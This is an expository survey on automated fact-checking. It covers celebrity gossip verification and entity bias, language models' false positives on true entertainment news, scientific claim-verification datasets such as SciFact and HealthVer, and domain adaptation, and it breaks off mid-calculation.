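Michael Lewittes, a former gossip columnist, co-founded Gossip Cop in 2009. According to Poynter (2012), he and his staff spent much of their time phoning and emailing stars, advisers and other contacts from his two decades in the business. The Click's *Is The Entertainment Website 'Gossip Cop' Journalism?* (2019) describes how they also asked spokespersons for comment and searched interviews and social media. If a magazine reported that Kim Kardashian had left Kanye West, for example, they would look for an Instagram post in which she said she loved him.

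A claim verifier could find the interviews and posts, but not the phone calls. The only public record of a call was Gossip Cop's own article, which often cited an unnamed source. In an example from Columbia Journalism Review's *Gawker Ranks the Rumor Mills* (2010), In Touch magazine cited "insiders" for a story that Britney Spears was angry about a secret plan to revamp her image, and Gossip Cop replied that a source close to her called it "b.s." Lewittes argued that his sources were better than the magazine's. He may have been right, but neither a reader nor a program could check. In a radio interview with WNYC Studios, he said he wished both partners would deny a false rumour themselves, but that people don't like to discuss their personal lives on the record.

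On-the-record denials can also be false, because the people who know most about a private event often have the most reason to hide it. One celebrity told Gossip Cop that she was not pregnant, then told a television show the next day that she was. A verifier that checked the rumour between the two statements would have found her denial and labelled a true story false.

Some stories did not fit the site's ratings. One said that Rihanna had gone out in a see-through top without realising it. Lewittes told Poynter that the first part was true and deserved a 10, while the second was false and deserved a 0. The site published the story without a rating.

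Lewittes sold Gossip Cop in 2019. In September 2021 it merged with another site, Suggest, which reportedly kept debunking tabloid stories for another year. A verifier that searches for professional fact-checks of new celebrity rumours now has one fewer source.

### A separation that stayed private for seven years

Will Smith and Jada Pinkett Smith married in 1997, and rumours about their marriage show that decisive evidence can arrive months after a claim. In the WNYC Studios interview, Lewittes dismissed an In Touch report that they had split because they were still together months later. In August 2015 the gossip site RadarOnline cited an insider who said the couple would announce their split at the end of the summer. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Gossip site reports Will and Jada Pinkett Smith split* reports that Gossip Cop quoted an unnamed source who called the story untrue, and that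 Smith wrote on Facebook that they were not getting a divorce.

Gossip Cop was right that Will Smith and Jada Pinkett Smith did not divorce. But in October 2023 Pinkett Smith revealed that they had lived "completely separate lives" since 2016, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *Will and Jada Pinkett Smith were already separated for 6 years* (2023). For seven years, anyone who checked whether they had separated would have found no court filing and plenty of reassurance. Pinkett Smith said on her talk show that her family would never split up, and Essence's *Why Jada Pinkett Smith Says Divorcing Will Smith* described the household as solid.

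Smith's 2015 denial was about divorce, and a couple can live apart without divorcing. A verifier that treated "not divorcing" as "not separated" could have quoted the couple themselves and still been wrong from 2016 onwards.

The 2015 story is also hard to label. Its prediction of an announcement was false. But according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2015), it also described the couple as exhausted from keeping up the appearance of a happy marriage. Pinkett Smith later said that by 2016 they were exhausted with trying. If a dataset marks the whole article fake, a classifier trained on it will treat both parts as invented.

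The divorce rumour returned in 2026, in a post with about 5.3 million views. DigitEYE India's *Is Will Smith and Jada Pinkett Smith getting a divorce?* (2026) reviewed earlier interviews and a joint appearance at Paris Fashion Week in January, and searched for court documents or statements from representatives. It found no sign of a divorce and rated the claim false. That verdict goes slightly further than the evidence, because a couple can plan a divorce before filing anything, and these two had appeared together while living apart. IBTimes UK's *Will Smith, Jada Pinkett-Smith Divorce Rumours Explained* gives a better reason to reject the rumour, because it traced the story to a self-described parody page that imitates a celebrity news outlet. On a similar claim, Snopes said more carefully that there was no evidence Smith had filed for divorce.

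### Claims that later events cannot settle

Many rumours are confirmed or disproved with time. In 2010 the gossip site Gawker checked which of the break-ups, marriages and pregnancies reported by five celebrity weeklies over 20 months had turned out to be true. Us Weekly was the most accurate and Star the least, according to Columbia Journalism Review. This method works for events that become public within months, but it would have counted an accurate report of the Smiths' separation in 2016 as a mistake because the separation stayed private for longer.

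Checking a claim against later events cannot work for the story about Spears, because no later event would show whether she had been privately angry. The only defensible verdict on such a claim is "unverified", which may never change, and an article classifier with two labels cannot give that verdict.

Dated photographs and reports of public appearances are less useful for checking celebrity stories than they seem. For the Celebrity dataset, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues wanted to pair a false story that Jennifer Aniston had fought with her husband with a true one. They passed over a denial because it used nearly the same words, and chose an article about the couple enjoying dinner on the date of the alleged fight. The article makes the fight less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a couple can have dinner and argue on the same day.

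Other entertainment claims are as easy to check as any in the news. Lewittes thought it would be odd to put a truth rating on verified box office figures. Deaths are usually easy to check too. Researchers have used Wikidata, a public database, to sort 4,007 reports of celebrity deaths on Twitter, and about 15% were fake. The hardest claims to check are therefore those about relationships, feelings and motives, which are the main subjects of gossip.

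Even a public event may need interpreting. The broadcast of the 2022 Academy Awards shows Will Smith slapping the presenter, Chris Rock, but Jada Pinkett Smith said she at first thought it was part of a skit. Viewers have to use what they know about awards shows and the people on stage to judge whether a scene is staged, and a detector that reads a transcript has even less information.

### The knowledge that is missing

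A detector can still estimate how plausible a rumour is when the direct evidence is private. If two people are reported to have had dinner together, it matters whether they are filming a series or divorced last year, so it helps to know who is connected to whom. It also helps to know about past hoaxes, since the same rumours come back with a new date, and about each outlet's record, which Gawker was trying to measure.

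All of this background knowledge can mislead. A detector that had learned from years of false reports about the Smiths would have been especially confident in wrongly labelling a true report in 2017 as false. Outlets with poor reputations also break true stories. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* cites TMZ, which reported Michael Jackson's death nearly an hour before the television networks confirmed it, and the National Enquirer, which exposed the politician John Edwards's affair when the mainstream press would not pursue it.

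A language model picks up such background from its training text, which covers people very unevenly. A film star may appear in many thousands of articles and a regional singer in only a handful, so the model has few chances to learn whom the singer married. It also has no information about events after its training text ends. A model trained on text up to September 2023 would have absorbed seven years of articles that treated the Smiths as a couple living together, and that text would have supported labelling the true story fake a month later.

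A detector can find the missing knowledge by searching for the people in a story. *ZoFia* (2025) combines this entity-guided retrieval with zero-shot detection. A search in October 2023 would have corrected the model's mistake because newspapers had widely reported the interview by then, but a search in 2019 would have returned the reassurances instead.

### When a name becomes a cue

A detector with little information about a person may still learn to treat their name as a sign of fake news, as the headline classifier trained on FakeNewsNet did with the name Brad Pitt. Researchers call this entity bias. *Generalizing to the Future* (Zhu, Sheng and colleagues, 2022) treats it as an obstacle to detecting fake news from later periods, when the same people may be in the news for other reasons.

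Suppose that half of the articles in a training set are fake, but 90% of those that mention a certain actor are. A classifier that treats words as independent evidence will multiply the odds of "fake" by 9 whenever the name appears. The actor then gets divorced, and a sober report quotes the court filing. The other words in the report favor "real" by 4 to 1. The combined odds of "fake" are 9 × 1/4 = 2.25, or a probability of 69%, so the classifier rejects a documented story because it names the actor.

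Health detectors have the same problem. *Enhancing Disinformation Detection with Explainable AI and Named Entity Replacement* (2025) reports that a disinformation detector had serious trouble with the names of countries, cities, people and companies, because they appeared rarely in the data and sometimes mostly in one class. Its examples include claims that a Sri Lankan herbal drink cures all virus infections and that Bolivia approved chlorine dioxide against COVID-19. The paper proposes using a second model to replace each name with its category, such as "person" or "country".

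Removing names does little harm to the claim about the drink, which is false wherever the drink comes from, but it would make most gossip impossible to check. "Person and person have separated" is true of some couples and false of others, and without the names a reader can't tell which, however much they know. Deciding whether to remove names is therefore harder for entertainment detectors, because the names that produce the bias are also what a reader would need to check the story.

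Language models can be biased even without training on labelled fake news. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how favourably models treat particular people, companies and other entities, and compared this with their F1 scores on several tasks. Scores were generally highest for entities the models treated with about average favourability, and lower for those they favoured or disfavoured. Most entities scored close to the average, but some scored well below it, and the companies among these were mostly non-Western or state-owned. This is only a correlation, and the models may have seen less reliable text about those companies, in which case a lack of knowledge would explain both the bias and the errors.

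### True gossip that language models call fake

In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Huiqian Lai tested whether language models distrust entertainment news more than hard news. Lai took articles that GossipCop labels real and had DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the models tested, sort them by genre. In a check on 400 GossipCop articles, real and fake, its genre labels matched those of two human coders 93% of the time. The comparison used 1,421 entertainment stories and 379 hard-news stories.

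Much of the hard news is also about celebrities. Examples include a toxicology report on the musician Prince, an arrest warrant for an actor and new Oscars rules to prevent another envelope mix-up. The two groups therefore differ less in whom they cover than in their tone and evidence. The evidence for hard news is often an official document.

Four models read each article without any outside evidence. They had to answer "real" or "fake" and add a credibility score and a one-sentence reason. These are their false-positive rates:

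| Model | Entertainment | Hard news | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% | 10.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% | 8.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.2 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.2 points |

The small number of hard-news stories makes the gaps imprecise. The 95% intervals are about 7 to 13 points for DeepSeek and 5 to 13 for GPT-5.2, so chance is unlikely to explain either gap. Both models wrongly flagged 135 of the same entertainment stories. If their errors were unrelated, the overlap would be about 52, so the same features probably mislead both.

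Claude and Gemini judge gossip without this penalty, but their low false-positive rates don't establish that they judge it well. A model that called nearly everything real would also have a false-positive rate near 1%, and Lai reports recall only for DeepSeek. In addition, "real" in GossipCop means that a trusted publisher ran the story, so a few of the apparent false positives may be correct.

### Is it the style?

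If the breathless tone of gossip leads the models to label true stories fake, rewriting those stories as hard news should reduce the errors. Lai had DeepSeek rewrite 50 of the true entertainment stories in a hard-news style and gave both versions to all four models. None of them made fewer errors on the rewrites. DeepSeek labelled five stories fake in each version, correcting three errors but making three new ones. The number of stories labelled fake rose from 11 to 16 for GPT-5.2, from one to two for Claude, and from none to one for Gemini.

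This is evidence against tone as the main cause, but the rewrites changed more than tone. They averaged 139 words, compared with 231 for the originals, and kept only about half of the named people, places and organisations. A model would need those details to connect a story with anything it had learned in training. GPT-5.2 may have judged more stories to be fake because the rewrites were vaguer, which could have hidden a real benefit from the calmer style.

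The models' stated reasons suggest a different explanation. Lai read 85 cases in which DeepSeek or GPT-5.2 had labelled a true entertainment story as fake. In 29, the stated reason was that a claim about private life was hard to verify. In 21, it was that entertainment journalism is unreliable as a genre, and six cases included both reasons. The other 29 fitted neither pattern. These proportions are only suggestive, because one person coded a convenience sample and a model's one-sentence reason may not reflect how it reached its answer.

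The first pattern arises partly because the models could answer only "real" or "fake", even when they had no evidence about a couple's marriage and should have reported uncertainty. When uncertain, DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 seem to have sometimes answered "fake", while Claude and Gemini may have answered "real". This cannot explain every case. GPT-5.2 labelled a report about legal filings involving the Kardashian family fake in both versions, although legal filings are among the best evidence available for celebrity gossip.

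### A better prompt and an unstable verdict

Lai tried four other prompts. The first reminded the model that public records and official statements can often verify celebrity news, the second told it to identify the specific claims first, and the third combined the two. The fourth told the model that it was a fact-checker with expertise in entertainment journalism and should judge only the article's specific claims. Only the fourth looked promising in small pilot tests, so Lai tested it on all 249 entertainment stories that DeepSeek had wrongly flagged.

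DeepSeek first judged the same 249 stories again with the original prompt. It changed its verdict from fake to real on 94 of them (38%), even though the models were set to give the most repeatable answers possible. The expert prompt corrected 77 (50%) of the 155 stories that DeepSeek still called fake.

Some of those 77 corrections may be due to the same instability. A third run with the original prompt would probably also have changed a few of the 155 verdicts, and without that run it is unclear how many corrections came from the new wording. The rerun with the expert prompt also left out the 1,172 entertainment stories that DeepSeek had judged correctly the first time. Some of those could have changed to "fake", so that prompt's overall false-positive rate is unknown.

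The expert prompt did not make DeepSeek accept more fake stories as true. On 347 fake entertainment stories, recall was 51.3% with the original prompt and 53.9% with the expert prompt, a difference that chance could easily produce. The expert prompt did not help GPT-5.2. In the pilot test, it corrected three of 33 errors and turned seven correct verdicts into wrong ones.

The instability also affects the style test, which corrected three errors and introduced three new ones. Simply rerunning the 50 stories might give about the same result. Running such a model several times is therefore safer than trusting one answer about a single story. Lai tested models current in early 2026, and both the gap and the effect of the prompt may differ in newer ones.

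### What a flag is worth

A false-positive rate of 17.5% sounds tolerable until one counts the flagged stories. Let π be the share of stories that are fake, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. The detector's precision is then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

In GossipCop, 24% of the stories are fake, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about 240 fake stories and 760 real ones. DeepSeek, with a recall of 51.3% and a false-positive rate of 17.5%, would flag 123 of the fake stories and 133 of the real ones. Only 48% of the flagged stories would be fake. An editor who removed them all would delete more real stories than fake ones and leave 117 fakes in place.

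If DeepSeek had the same false-positive rate on entertainment as on hard news (7.4%) and its recall stayed the same, its precision on entertainment would be 69%, about 21 points higher than it is. At its actual false-positive rate, precision on entertainment would fall to 13% on a site where only 5% of stories are fake, meaning that roughly one in seven flagged stories would be fake.

These figures are for DeepSeek-V3.2 judging from the text alone. A publisher could improve on them by having the model search for evidence or allowing it to answer "unverified". A model with Gemini's false-positive rate would do far better if its recall were similar.

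### Readers who find gossip easier

The two volunteers in the study by Pérez-Rosas and colleagues classified celebrity news more accurately than news on six other topics, which counts against the idea that gossip is inherently hard to judge. They also agreed with each other slightly more often on celebrity news (73% of articles) than on the other topics (70%). The classifier with all features was more accurate than both volunteers on the other topics but less accurate than both on celebrity news.

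One explanation is that the volunteers had background knowledge that the classifier lacked. They had rarely seen the stories before, but they probably knew who many of the celebrities were and what kinds of stories tabloids tend to make up. If so, gossip is easier to judge than other news for readers with that knowledge, and harder for a program without it.

The two sets of fakes also differ in ways that would help readers spot fake celebrity news even if they had never heard of the people in it. The crowdworkers who wrote the fakes on the other topics had instructions to keep the original names and avoid anything unrealistic. The celebrity fakes came from the web, where writers had no such instructions, and contained more words for emotions and for seeing and hearing than the true stories did. To separate knowledge from style, researchers could show the same stories to people who follow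 celebrity news and people who don't. If knowledge matters rather than style, only the first group should do well.

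## Checking scientific and medical claims against published evidence

Researchers publish their findings, so anyone checking a claim about a drug or a gene can search the published literature, where the answer should be, whereas a celebrity couple can keep a separation private for years. The biomedical dataset SciFact tests how well systems check claims against published research under favourable conditions. Systems do much worse on later datasets, which are closer to what a fact-checker faces.

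### From a claim to a verdict

Wadden and colleagues based SciFact's claims on sentences in which scientists cite a paper and sum up its findings. Annotators read a citing sentence without seeing the cited abstract and wrote claims about single findings. A cited paper usually supports the sentence that cites it, so an expert also wrote negated versions of some claims, avoiding obvious signs such as the word "not". Other annotators compared each claim with the cited abstract, chose a label and marked the sentences that justified it.

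One of the claims is that the drug rapamycin slows aging in fruit flies. VeriSci, the baseline system, checks such a claim in three steps:

1. It uses TF-IDF to compare the claim with all 5,183 abstracts and keeps the three closest matches.
2. A language model reads each sentence of those abstracts alongside the claim and scores how likely it is to be evidence. VeriSci keeps the sentences above a threshold. Here it should keep the one reporting that adult *Drosophila* lived longer on rapamycin.
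3. A second model reads the claim with the chosen sentences and answers that they support it, refute it or contain too little information.

The right verdict is "supports", but VeriSci got the claim wrong even though it found the right abstract. Wadden and colleagues list this among the errors that take background knowledge to avoid, because the system has to connect *Drosophila* with fruit flies. A current language model would be unlikely to make that mistake. Other errors involved statistics. For the claim that weight-loss surgery improves the resolution of diabetes, the evidence was a hazard ratio of 9.29. A ratio above 1 means that an event was more likely. In medicine that event is often harmful, but here it was recovery.

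VeriSci had an F1 score of 0.47 when it had to find the evidence, label it correctly and pick out the right sentences. The score rose to 0.73 when the system received the right abstracts, and to 0.83 when it also received the right sentences. All three steps therefore caused a substantial share of the errors.

### What a public record adds

In SciFact, the evidence is an abstract that any reader can find through its citation, whereas Gossip Cop's staff often relied on phone calls that nobody else could check. Scientific terms are also more stable. "Rapamycin" means the same compound in every paper, but "split" in a gossip story can mean a divorce, a separation or a temporary rift. An abstract normally states its main finding outright, so a checker rarely has to infer it the way one might infer a romance from a photograph of two people at dinner.

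The labels are consistent. When second annotators relabelled 232 pairs of claims and abstracts, their agreement score with the original labels was 0.75, where 1 would be perfect.

SciFact's labels are also hard to predict from the claims alone. A baseline that saw only the claim was right 44.5% of the time, and always answering "supports" would have scored 41%. The best model reached 81.9% when given the evidence sentences that annotators had selected. Unlike an article classifier on GossipCop, a verifier needs evidence to do well on SciFact.

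These conditions result partly from how Wadden and colleagues built SciFact. They wrote each claim from a sentence that cites a paper in the collection, so the collection always contained a relevant paper. The cited papers came from well-regarded journals and had at least ten citations each. No claim in the dataset has both a supporting abstract and a refuting one.

### From five thousand abstracts to half a million

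*SciFact-Open* (Wadden, Lo and colleagues, 2022) kept 279 of SciFact's test claims and enlarged the collection to 500,000 biomedical abstracts. Because nobody could read every abstract for every claim, experts read only the 732 claim-abstract pairs that four existing systems had most confidently identified as evidence. Of these, 251 did contain evidence.

Five systems' F1 scores fell from between 0.68 and 0.73 on the original collection of abstracts to between 0.36 and 0.52 on the larger one. The claims were the same, so the extra abstracts caused the losses. VerT5erini's precision fell from 64% to 25% because it labeled many irrelevant abstracts as evidence. MultiVerS kept its precision of 74%, but its recall fell from 71% to 41%. Wadden and colleagues attribute the difference between the two systems mainly to training. VerT5erini was trained without extra irrelevant abstracts, while MultiVerS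 was trained with 20 for every relevant one.

Some of the apparent errors may be correct, because the scoring treats any evidence that no expert has read as a mistake. When Wadden and colleagues left a system's own predictions out of the experts' reading list, its score usually fell by about 15% in relative terms. The fifth system, ARSJoint, had contributed nothing to that list, so its score of 0.41 is probably too low.

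The amount of published evidence also varies widely between claims. The experts found 19 abstracts on the claim that genes partly determine obesity. For 125 of the 279 claims they found just one, so a verifier that misses it has no evidence to check the claim against. They found none for another 73.

### Studies that seem to disagree

Of the 81 claims in SciFact-Open with at least two relevant abstracts, 16 had both supporting and refuting evidence. One of these claims is that drinking alcohol reduces the risk of cancer. Most of the abstracts refute it, but one suggests that drinking may lower the risk of thyroid cancer. Both findings can be true, because one is about cancer in general and the other is about a single type.

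Claims and the evidence for them often differ in scope. Annotators found a difference in 91 of 206 pairs (44%). For example, a study of women with gynaecological cancers counts as support for the claim that teaching hospitals provide better care than other hospitals. The claim is clear without added context, but it is much broader than the evidence. Readers who saw only a verdict of "supports" would not know that the study covered one kind of patient. Wadden and colleagues suggest that a system should rewrite the claim to fit each abstract, so that readers learn when it holds.

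### Health claims in everyday words

People who share health advice rarely phrase it like a citation. In *Evidence-based Fact-Checking of Health-related Claims*, Sarrouti, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2021) searched Bing for 80 common questions about COVID-19 and extracted 1,855 claims from the results. They paired these claims with statements from scientific abstracts to create HealthVer, a dataset of 14,330 labelled pairs.

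A BERT model trained on SciFact had a macro-F1 of 0.37 on HealthVer, compared with 0.74 for one trained on HealthVer. Size could explain part of the gap, since SciFact has 809 training claims and HealthVer has 10,590 training pairs. But a model trained on FEVER, which has about 145,000 claims based on Wikipedia, scored 0.36, so more data did not help when the claims and evidence were so different from HealthVer's.

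Everyday claims are often vague or contain several facts. One example is "Vitamins C and D may help your immune system fight COVID-19". Sarrouti and colleagues told annotators to label a claim-evidence pair "supports" if the evidence backed one of the facts and was neutral on the rest. Under that rule, a study of vitamin D alone could support the claim about both vitamins.

Another claim in HealthVer is that vitamin D lowers the risk of COVID-19. One study compared 51 countries and found no correlation between vitamin D levels and recovery or death rates, and the annotators labelled it "refutes". Another found that 21.6% of people who were probably deficient would test positive, compared with 12.2% of those who probably were not, and they labelled it "supports". The studies measured different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Neither tested the effect of giving people vitamin D,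 so neither can establish that taking it lowers the risk. Even if a verifier reproduced both labels, a reader would still not know whether it does.

### Real papers behind false claims

A false health claim may cite a genuine paper. In *Missci*, Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024) examined 527 articles from HealthFeedback, a site that works with scientists to check health claims. Of these, 150 dealt with a misrepresented scientific publication. The researchers reconstructed 184 of the arguments and found 435 gaps between what the papers reported and what the claims concluded.

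One claim was that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. The cited study found that chloroquine, a closely related drug, reduced infection with a coronavirus. However, the researchers tested it on cells in a laboratory, not on patients, and the virus was SARS-CoV-1, which does not cause COVID-19. Because one sentence in the study seems to support the claim, a verifier that selects the sentence closest to the claim could return "supports" without making an obvious mistake at any step.

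Glockner and colleagues gave language models a claim, the finding behind it and a plain summary of the detail that undermined the claim, then asked them to state and classify the faulty reasoning. GPT-4 correctly classified at least one fallacy in 57% of the arguments, compared with 26% for random answers. The test contained no accurate claims, so it did not measure how often GPT-4 would find fallacies in sound arguments. Newer models would probably do better than GPT-4.

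The plain summaries made the task easier, because fact-checkers had written them to explain the error. In *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (2024), Glockner and colleagues replaced them with passages from the papers. When looking for the passage a claim was based on, GPT-4 ranked a correct one first in 74% of cases, compared with 36% for a random order. Passages that undermine a claim are harder to find, because a description of cell cultures, for example, is relevant only if the reader notices that the claim is about patients. Existing fact-checking models struggled to refute claims using the papers' passages, which sometimes led language models to accept false claims as true. Better retrieval would not prevent this, because the misleading passage comes from the paper that the verifier should read.

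### Transfer between eleven datasets

These problems arise even when a verifier checks the kind of claim it was built for. Pan, Zhang and Kan (2023), in *Investigating Zero- and Few-shot Generalization in Fact Verification*, tested what happens when the kind of claim changes. They prepared 11 datasets from eight sources, trained RoBERTa on one and tested it on the others. They supplied the evidence each time, so retrieval failures could not affect the results.

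The table shows macro-F1 for five of the datasets. Each row is a training set, and each of the last five columns is a test set. FEVER and VitaminC contain claims based on Wikipedia, and Climate-FEVER contains real climate claims checked against Wikipedia.

| Trained on | Training examples | FEVER | VitaminC | Climate-FEVER | SciFact | PubHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 145,327 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
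| VitaminC | 370,653 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Climate-FEVER | 6,140 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| SciFact | 868 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| PubHealth | 8,370 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.72 |

The model trained on FEVER scored 0.56 on SciFact, slightly higher than the 0.54 scored by the model trained on SciFact. On PubHealth, the FEVER model scored 0.22, compared with 0.72 for the model trained on PubHealth. The model trained on SciFact had the lowest score on PubHealth, even though both datasets cover health.

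Training set size explains much of FEVER's success on SciFact. When Pan and colleagues used only 800 examples from each dataset, the FEVER-trained model's score on SciFact fell to 0.20, about the score from always answering "supports". The SciFact-trained model was also a weak comparison, with an F1 of only 0.18 on refuted claims. Training on FEVER can still help a model check scientific claims. In the original SciFact experiments, training on FEVER before SciFact raised accuracy from 75.7% to 81.9%.

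Size cannot explain the failure on PubHealth, where always answering "supports" would score about 0.25. One cause is the mix of labels. Only 4% of PubHealth's claims are labelled "not enough information", compared with 26% in FEVER. When Pan and colleagues removed that label and retrained the models, the FEVER model scored 0.58 on PubHealth and 0.87 on SciFact. The third label was therefore a large part of the problem on PubHealth, but the model still scored 29 points lower there than on SciFact.

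The form of the evidence may explain some of that gap. PubHealth's evidence consists of journalists' explanations averaging 138 tokens, while FEVER's averages 36. Models trained on short evidence also generally did better. A model trained on FEVER with whole paragraphs as evidence scored 0.28 on SciFact's selected sentences, half the score of the model trained on FEVER's sentences.

Pan and colleagues also compared crowdworkers' claims with real-world claims. Models trained on crowdworkers' claims lost 37% of their in-domain score when tested on real-world claims, while models trained on one set of real-world claims lost 56% on another. When each training set had 800 examples, real-world claims had a slight advantage, so the first result mostly reflects the size of the Wikipedia datasets. The division is also doubtful, since Pan and colleagues count SciFact's claims as real-world, whereas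 Sarrouti and colleagues call them synthetic because annotators wrote them.

### Nine models that had to find their own evidence

In August 2026, Usmanova and colleagues compared nine models on SciFact, ClimateCheck, AVeriTeC and Climate-FEVER, none of which is about entertainment. They tested retrieval as well as verdicts. Two of the models, AIC CTU and SANCTUARY, had come first and second in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition. The competition allowed only openly available models, at most 23 GB of graphics memory and one minute per claim, so stronger systems exist.

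Both competition systems use dense retrieval, which represents texts as lists of numbers and matches them by similar meaning instead of shared words. The next table shows the share of the relevant evidence that appears in the top five and top 20 results. AVeriTeC uses a different test of relevance, so only comparisons within a dataset are meaningful.

| Method | SciFact, top 5 | SciFact, top 20 | AVeriTeC, top 5 | AVeriTeC, top 20 |
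|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching (TF-IDF) | 22% | 81% | 13% | 13% |
| SANCTUARY | 65% | 68% | 8% | 17% |
| AIC CTU | 73% | 75% | 7% | 8% |

With five documents, dense retrieval is easily the best method on SciFact but does worse than word matching on AVeriTeC. With 20 documents, word matching does better on SciFact and SANCTUARY does better on AVeriTeC. The best method therefore depends on both the subject and the number of documents the verdict stage can process.

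The 22% is suspiciously low. Wadden and colleagues also used word matching on the same abstracts, and their results imply that the top three documents contained at least 54% of the evidence. Their test claims may have differed, but that is very unlikely to explain such a large gap. The advantage of dense retrieval on SciFact is probably smaller than it appears in the table.

The verdict scores below are macro-F1. Usmanova and colleagues tested two general language models, Llama 8B and 70B, with and without retrieved evidence.

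| Model | Sees evidence | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | Climate-FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | No | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | No | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Word counts (BM25) | No | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| DistilRoBERTa | No | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Longformer | No | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Llama 8B | No | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
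| Llama 70B | No | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Llama 8B | Yes | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Llama 70B | Yes | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| SANCTUARY | Yes | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| AIC CTU | Yes | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

SANCTUARY's score falls 39 points from SciFact to ClimateCheck, the largest drop in the table. On ClimateCheck, every trained claim-only model beats every system that reads evidence. The subject alone probably doesn't explain the drop, because ClimateCheck also has a much larger collection, and its posts share even fewer words with their evidence than SciFact's claims do. SANCTUARY got five of AVeriTeC's six climate claims right, but six claims are too few to be conclusive.

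The size of the fall is uncertain. Usmanova and colleagues also report F1 for each verdict, and on ClimateCheck those figures average 0.51 for SANCTUARY, 0.41 for AIC CTU and 0.50 for Llama 70B with evidence. They do not explain why these averages differ from the overall scores. If the per-verdict figures are right, SANCTUARY lost 19 points instead of 39, and evidence helped Llama 70B. The trained claim-only models score higher either way.

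The claim-only models' lead may reflect the dataset more than the value of evidence. Usmanova and colleagues count 3,199 claims in ClimateCheck and 7,675 in Climate-FEVER, but ClimateCheck has fewer than 1,000 distinct claims, and Climate-FEVER has 1,535, each with five sentences of evidence. They were therefore probably counting claim-evidence pairs. They removed duplicate claims, but these totals suggest that repeats remained. If the same claim appeared in both the training and test sets, a claim-only model could have recognised it from training.

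### The same model with better evidence

To separate the effect of retrieval from the models' own judgment, Usmanova and colleagues gave the two Llama models the documents or passages that human annotators had attached to each claim. Accuracy was 14 to 22 points higher than with retrieved evidence, including 18 or 19 points higher on SciFact. They conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck.

This fits SciFact better than ClimateCheck. On ClimateCheck, retrieved evidence lowered the accuracy of the two models by 24 and 19 points compared with no evidence, and gold evidence recovered only 14 and 15 of those points. If those figures are right, both models were still less accurate with gold evidence than with no evidence, by 10 and 4 points.

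The same team repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, on small samples. In one version, the model could ask for a second search when it was unsure. These are its accuracies:

| Evidence | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 69% |
| One search by word matching | 38% | 60% |
| Second search allowed | 48% | 56% |
| Gold evidence | 87% | 71% |

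On AVeriTeC, a poor search more than halved the model's accuracy, but the documents may not have misled it. If the prompt resembled the one for Llama, the model had to judge whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim, and should have answered that irrelevant documents are insufficient. That answer counts as an error when the label is "refuted", but it does less harm than calling a true claim false. Memorised fact-checks may also have helped the model reach 81% accuracy without evidence.

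On ClimateCheck, this model got only one more claim right out of 55 with gold evidence than with no evidence, so better retrieval would have improved its results by almost nothing. Some of the remaining errors may come from the labels. Usmanova and colleagues had two language models review 40 errors from all four datasets, and both models attributed 38% to wrong or debatable labels. The researchers advise against relying on differences of less than about five points.

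### When direct checking holds

Published evidence can settle a claim directly if researchers have studied that exact question and their results agree. The verifier must also find those results and notice any difference from the claim in patients, dose or outcome. The rapamycin claim comes close to meeting these conditions, at least for the finding in the cited abstract. The hydroxychloroquine claim did not come close when people first cited the cell study, because a result in cells does not show what happens in patients.

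Better datasets can produce verdicts that come closer to answering readers' questions. In *HealthFC*, medical experts judged whether each of 750 health claims was true and backed their verdicts with clinical studies. CliniFact, described in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), also focuses on clinical research. A label based on suitable trials is more informative about a treatment than one that records only how a claim relates to a single abstract.

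The choice of sources matters when checking scientific claims. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) used two automatic tools to check the same 15,000 passages of scientific text written by language models. One tool compared the passages with survey papers and the other with recent Google results. The correlation between their scores was only 0.22, and in a small human study such tools agreed only modestly with experts.

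The same conditions apply outside science. Published box office figures, for example, meet them better than the two studies of vitamin D and COVID-19 do.

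## What adaptation methods repair and what they leave

If nobody has published evidence about a story yet, a claim verifier can only return "insufficient". To judge the story anyway, a platform can use its text and any labelled news it holds on other subjects. Domain adaptation is meant to make that labelled news more useful by training a detector on one or more source domains and adjusting it to a target domain, where labels are scarce or missing. The methods rest on different assumptions about what stays the same between the source and target domains.

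### From gossip to COVID-19

Mao and colleagues wanted to detect false news early in an outbreak, before anyone has labelled it. Their target was MM-COVID, a set of 6,067 articles about COVID-19, and one of their source datasets was GossipCop, which covers entertainment news. They measured how often each article uses exclamation marks and divided the range of frequencies into ten equal bands. In the second-lowest band, about 64% of the COVID-19 articles are fake, compared with about 21% of the entertainment articles.

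A different share of fakes overall cannot explain this gap, because the shares are almost the same: 21.7% for COVID-19 and 23.2% for entertainment. Under pure label shift, the odds that an article is fake would change by the same factor in every band:

factor = (0.217 / 0.783) / (0.232 / 0.768) ≈ 0.92

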